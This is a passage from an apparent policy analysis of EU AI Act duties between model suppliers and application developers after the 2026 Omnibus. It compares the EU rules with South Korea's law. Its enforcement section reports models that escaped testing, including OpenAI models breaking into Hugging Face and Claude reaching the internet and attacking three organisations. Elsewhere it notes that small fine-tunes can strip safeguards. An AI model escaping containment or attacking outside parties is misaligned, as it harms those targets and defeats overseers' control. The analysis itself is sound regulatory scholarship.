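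The company that sold the assistant would then have to help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote this duty in July 2026. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing where relevant. This is close to what Barrett and colleagues wanted developers to supply with their models.

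However, the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor can therefore easily avoid having to help hospitals by stating this restriction in advance.

The triage start-up is in a different position because it buys a model and builds its own product, so Article 25 requires a written agreement between the start-up and its supplier. It must specify the information, technical access and other help that the start-up needs to comply with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching either duty of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

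The threat of a fine gives a start-up some bargaining power with a much larger supplier. But the two can disagree about what information is "necessary", and a supplier that finds the agreement too burdensome can refuse to sell for high-risk uses. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. It is hard to see how a developer that publishes its model's weights would sign an agreement with every company that downloads them. A licence might replace these agreements, but it cannot provide technical support.

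Some products will lose the Article 25 link altogether. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the main part of the AI Act and told the Commission to copy certain requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The list covers risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and incident reports, but leaves out Article 25. A company that builds a general-purpose model into an industrial robot would still receive the Article 53 documentation, but would have no statutory right to technical access or an account of the model's failure modes.

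Medical devices stay in the main part of the Act, but by August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act duties can be replaced by equivalent duties in product law. Article 25 is among the provisions the Commission may limit. Limiting it would be hard to justify for medical devices, because medical device law requires manufacturers to control their suppliers but gives them no similar right to a model developer's help.

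### How much fine-tuning makes a company a model developer

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can also take on the duties of a model developer. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the company counts as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for any other.

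The triage company would not come close. Suppose it fine-tunes a model with 200 billion parameters (its weights) on 100,000 past decisions by nurses. Each decision is about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, which makes 50 million tokens in all. A common estimate of training compute is six times the parameters times the tokens:

6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (5 × 10<sup>7</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP

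If the original model took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, the company would become a model provider only if it used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 170,000 times as much.

The test spares thousands of small companies from duties meant for the largest developers, and anyone can apply it before starting work. But it is a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous. Training on as few as 100 harmless examples can badly weaken a model's safeguards. At the same length, training on them would take 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the amount that triggers the duties.

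This matters less for the triage assistant because it is a high-risk system, so its developer will be responsible for its accuracy whatever happened to the model. The gap is wider for low-risk products. If a company fine-tunes a model for a recipe app and accidentally removes its refusal to discuss weapons, neither set of duties applies to the company, because the app is not a high-risk use and the modification is far below the compute threshold. The original developer still has to manage systemic risks. Unless it has published the weights, it could also restrict or monitor fine-tuning, as Williams and colleagues recommend.

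### One supervisor or two

The Commission alone enforces the rules on models, through the AI Office. National authorities supervise most applications. When one company builds both the model and the application, the AI Office supervises both. The Omnibus extended this to companies in the same group, so a developer cannot change regulators by moving its application into a subsidiary.

There are large exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in products covered by EU product law, such as medical devices. They also supervise AI for critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. If OpenAI sold a triage assistant in Europe as a medical device, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the assistant, just as if two unrelated companies had made them. If OpenAI sold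 software for ranking job applicants, the AI Office would supervise both layers, but a national authority would still supervise the employers who used it.

Medical regulators are better judges of triage than the AI Office would be, but leaving triage to them means that no single regulator sees the whole product. A national authority investigating missed strokes may need information about the model that the application developer does not have. The Act lets the authority request it from the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This should work for documents that the AI Office can obtain, but it will not help if nobody has tested the model on misspelled messages.

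A national authority that suspects a breach in an application supervised by the AI Office can also ask the office to look into it. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

### When a general assistant counts as high-risk

The Act could easily fail to cover people who ask a general assistant about chest pain, because a system's intended purpose depends on what its provider writes about it. In May 2026 the Commission proposed a partial solution.

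The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system presented as useful for almost anything as high-risk if its provider's materials do not "consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses". This applies in particular where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Adam Leon Smith notes in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (2026) that this differs from what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants.

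A provider can avoid the rules for high-risk uses by excluding those uses, but a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough. Under the draft, the exclusion doesn't count if the provider's examples, presentation or positioning of the product in effect promote the excluded use. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials.

If a company's terms rule out medical use but its advertisements show a parent asking whether a child's fever needs a trip to hospital, the exclusion would fail. The exclusion would probably succeed for a company that rules out medical use in its terms, manual and advertisements, and promotes its assistant only for office work, even if millions of people asked the assistant about chest pain. This is because, under the draft, the outcome depends mainly on how the provider presents the product. ChatGPT Health, if OpenAI offered it in the EU,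 would be much closer to the first case.

The draft may be open to challenge in court. The Act defines intended purpose by the provider's own materials and separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose. The law firm PLMJ thinks the Commission's interpretation blurs the two. This criticism is somewhat persuasive where the draft relies on what a system could foreseeably do. It is much less persuasive against the rule on inconsistent materials, because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes sales materials and statements as well as instructions.

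A general assistant that counted as high-risk might have to meet requirements for recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and triage at once. Few developers would attempt this when they could carefully exclude those uses instead. The exclusions would also release them from the duty to help a hospital that gives their assistant a high-risk purpose. The draft could therefore lead developers to be more honest about their assistants' limits while leaving hospitals and employers with less help. Developers might respond by selling a separate, better-documented version for high-risk uses, which would be good for companies that can afford it.

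The EU draft is stricter than US law about human review. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* notes that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. In the United States, the assistant may fall outside the FDA's control if a nurse can independently review its reasons. Under the EU draft, her review is one of the conditions for compliance and does not exempt the assistant from the rules.

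These guidelines are still a draft, which the European Commission published for comment on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It had apparently not published one by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle how much help a supplier must give.

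### What applies in December 2026

The model rules are in force and the main rules for high-risk applications are not.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to investigate and fine model developers |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists |
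| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The Omnibus delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when standards and guidance were ready, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final text sets fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the duties will apply even if the standards are still not ready.

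Article 25 is in the delayed part of the Act, so its duties to make a written agreement and to help a new provider are delayed too. Until December 2027 at the earliest, the Article 53 documentation is the main thing the triage company can demand from its model supplier under the Act. The delay is hard to defend for these two duties, because a company doesn't need a European technical standard to tell a customer how its model fails.

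The triage assistant is probably on both lists, as an emergency triage system and as a medical device. The Omnibus requires such products to go through the medical device approval procedure but does not clearly settle which start date applies, so a cautious company would prepare for the earlier one. European medical device law already applies.

A system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption also covers new copies of the unchanged product, so a company that sells its first triage assistant in November 2027 could keep selling it under the old rules. It is unclear whether a new version of the underlying model would count as a significant change. If it did, the model developer could bring its customer under the high-risk rules by releasing an update. Systems intended for public authorities, which may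 include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### One standard published, none requested for models

The Act describes its requirements broadly and leaves the details to harmonised standards. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies were supposed to finish the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The Parliament's research service reports that the first standard appeared in October 2026 and the rest were still in development.

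The published standard covers quality management, or how a company organises its work. A triage company can follow the required process without learning how many emergencies its assistant is allowed to miss. Standards on accuracy and risk management would be more useful for setting that limit, though they too may leave it to the company.

As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested a standard for models. It points developers to the Code of Practice, which it presents as comparable to a standard, although the code lets each company write its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code also has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. The Omnibus confirms that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity, so signing benefits companies less than CSET suggested. Companies can rely on the code to show how they comply, but the AI Office can still find that they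 do not.

There is also no standard for what model suppliers tell application developers. Without an agreed format for reporting error rates and test conditions, each supplier can describe its model differently, and developers cannot easily compare models. A standard reporting format would be far less ambitious than a safety standard for general-purpose models, and could probably come sooner.

### The first enforcement test

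The first serious test of the model rules concerns models that escaped from their developers' evaluations. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The AI Office has asked both companies for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that they had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's first requests to developers concerned security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

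The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies. The fine for a breach could be up to 3% of yearly sales.

The companies have a reasonable defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act on incidents during tests.

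The Commission's best answer may be in its July 2025 guidelines. Under them, a model's life begins with its main training run, and the developer should assess and reduce systemic risks continuously from then on. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This reading fits the Act's purpose, since a model can do damage before anyone sells it. But the guidelines are not binding, and the exemption is in the law itself. The dispute could end up in court.

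Incident reporting is another weak point. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, but the Act defines a serious incident as one that involves an AI system. Legislators wrote this definition for applications and never adapted it to models. The definition also requires a particular kind of harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or major disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that breaks into another company during testing is arguably an AI system, but the break-in may not cause any of these harms. The Code of Practice partly fills the gap by asking signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

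The definition fits the triage assistant well. If a missed stroke kills a patient, the application developer will have to tell a national authority once the high-risk duties begin. The weakness is that the Act does not require it to tell the model developer as well.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also covers both layers. It regulates "high-impact" uses, including health care, medical devices, hiring and loan assessment. It places safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI, with a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

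The Korean law applies both sets of duties to AI systems and has no separate legal category for general-purpose models. This makes the law simpler and avoids the EU's mismatch between its rules for models and its definition of an incident, which was written for systems. But the law suits suppliers that sell only a model, as a component, less well.

Enforcement is much lighter than in the EU. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a period of at least a year without fines. In the earlier example, a second nurse to check the triage labels cost $800,000 a year, so a company that considered only the fine would not pay for her. The law is a weak way to bind two companies to each other, though it may still influence companies that want government contracts or fear bad publicity.

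### Do the links work?

There is little evidence so far, because Article 25, which creates the strongest links, has not started to apply, and the AI Office has had power to enforce Article 53 for only four months. The AI Office's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic are not encouraging. The office found the companies' documents insufficient even though it has the power to fine, so a start-up with ten employees and no such power is unlikely to get better ones. But the office was asking about security failures, which companies have more reason to hide than the ordinary limits of their models.

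Application developers can complain to the AI Office if a model developer breaks the rules. A start-up may hesitate, since it depends on the model developer for its product and perhaps for its prices. A low number of complaints would therefore be poor evidence that customers are satisfied.

A better test would be to have independent engineers try to use the documentation that a sample of application developers received. They could check whether the documents reveal faults that testing later finds, such as errors on misspelled messages. They could also record how long suppliers took to answer questions and whether small customers got the same answers as large ones. The AI Office could run such a study before December 2027, while there is still time to change what the documentation must contain.

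### Too heavy or too weak

Many companies think the Act is too burdensome. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. That September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report urged the EU to become more competitive, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The EU's legislators partly agreed in the Omnibus, which describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected" and attributes this to late standards and slow national preparations.

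This complaint is strongest for small application developers. They must prove that a product is accurate and well controlled when the standards for doing so do not exist and much of the relevant information belongs to their supplier. The Omnibus gives them simplified paperwork and a lighter quality management system, neither of which gives them more information about the model.

Other critics think the Act is too weak and getting weaker. More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Omnibus plans in late 2025 as a retreat from existing protections. If an AI system wrongly rejects someone's loan application in 2027, that person will have less protection than they would have had under the original timetable. But the Omnibus also tightened some rules by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and adding fines for suppliers that fail to cooperate.

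The ban is an interesting model for other rules because it covers general-purpose systems without depending only on their declared purpose. A provider breaks it by selling a system that is intended to make such images, or one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and reproducibly make them without significant technical modification. Users break it when they use a system to make them. The Omnibus suggests safeguards ranging from cleaning the training data to filtering outputs and acting on reports of misuse, which involve work on the model as well as the application.

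The rule on emergency advice suggested earlier would be harder to write this way. It is usually clear whether an image shows what the law forbids, but even good triage advice is sometimes wrong. Legislators would have to decide how many errors are acceptable, a decision the EU has so far left to companies and standards bodies.
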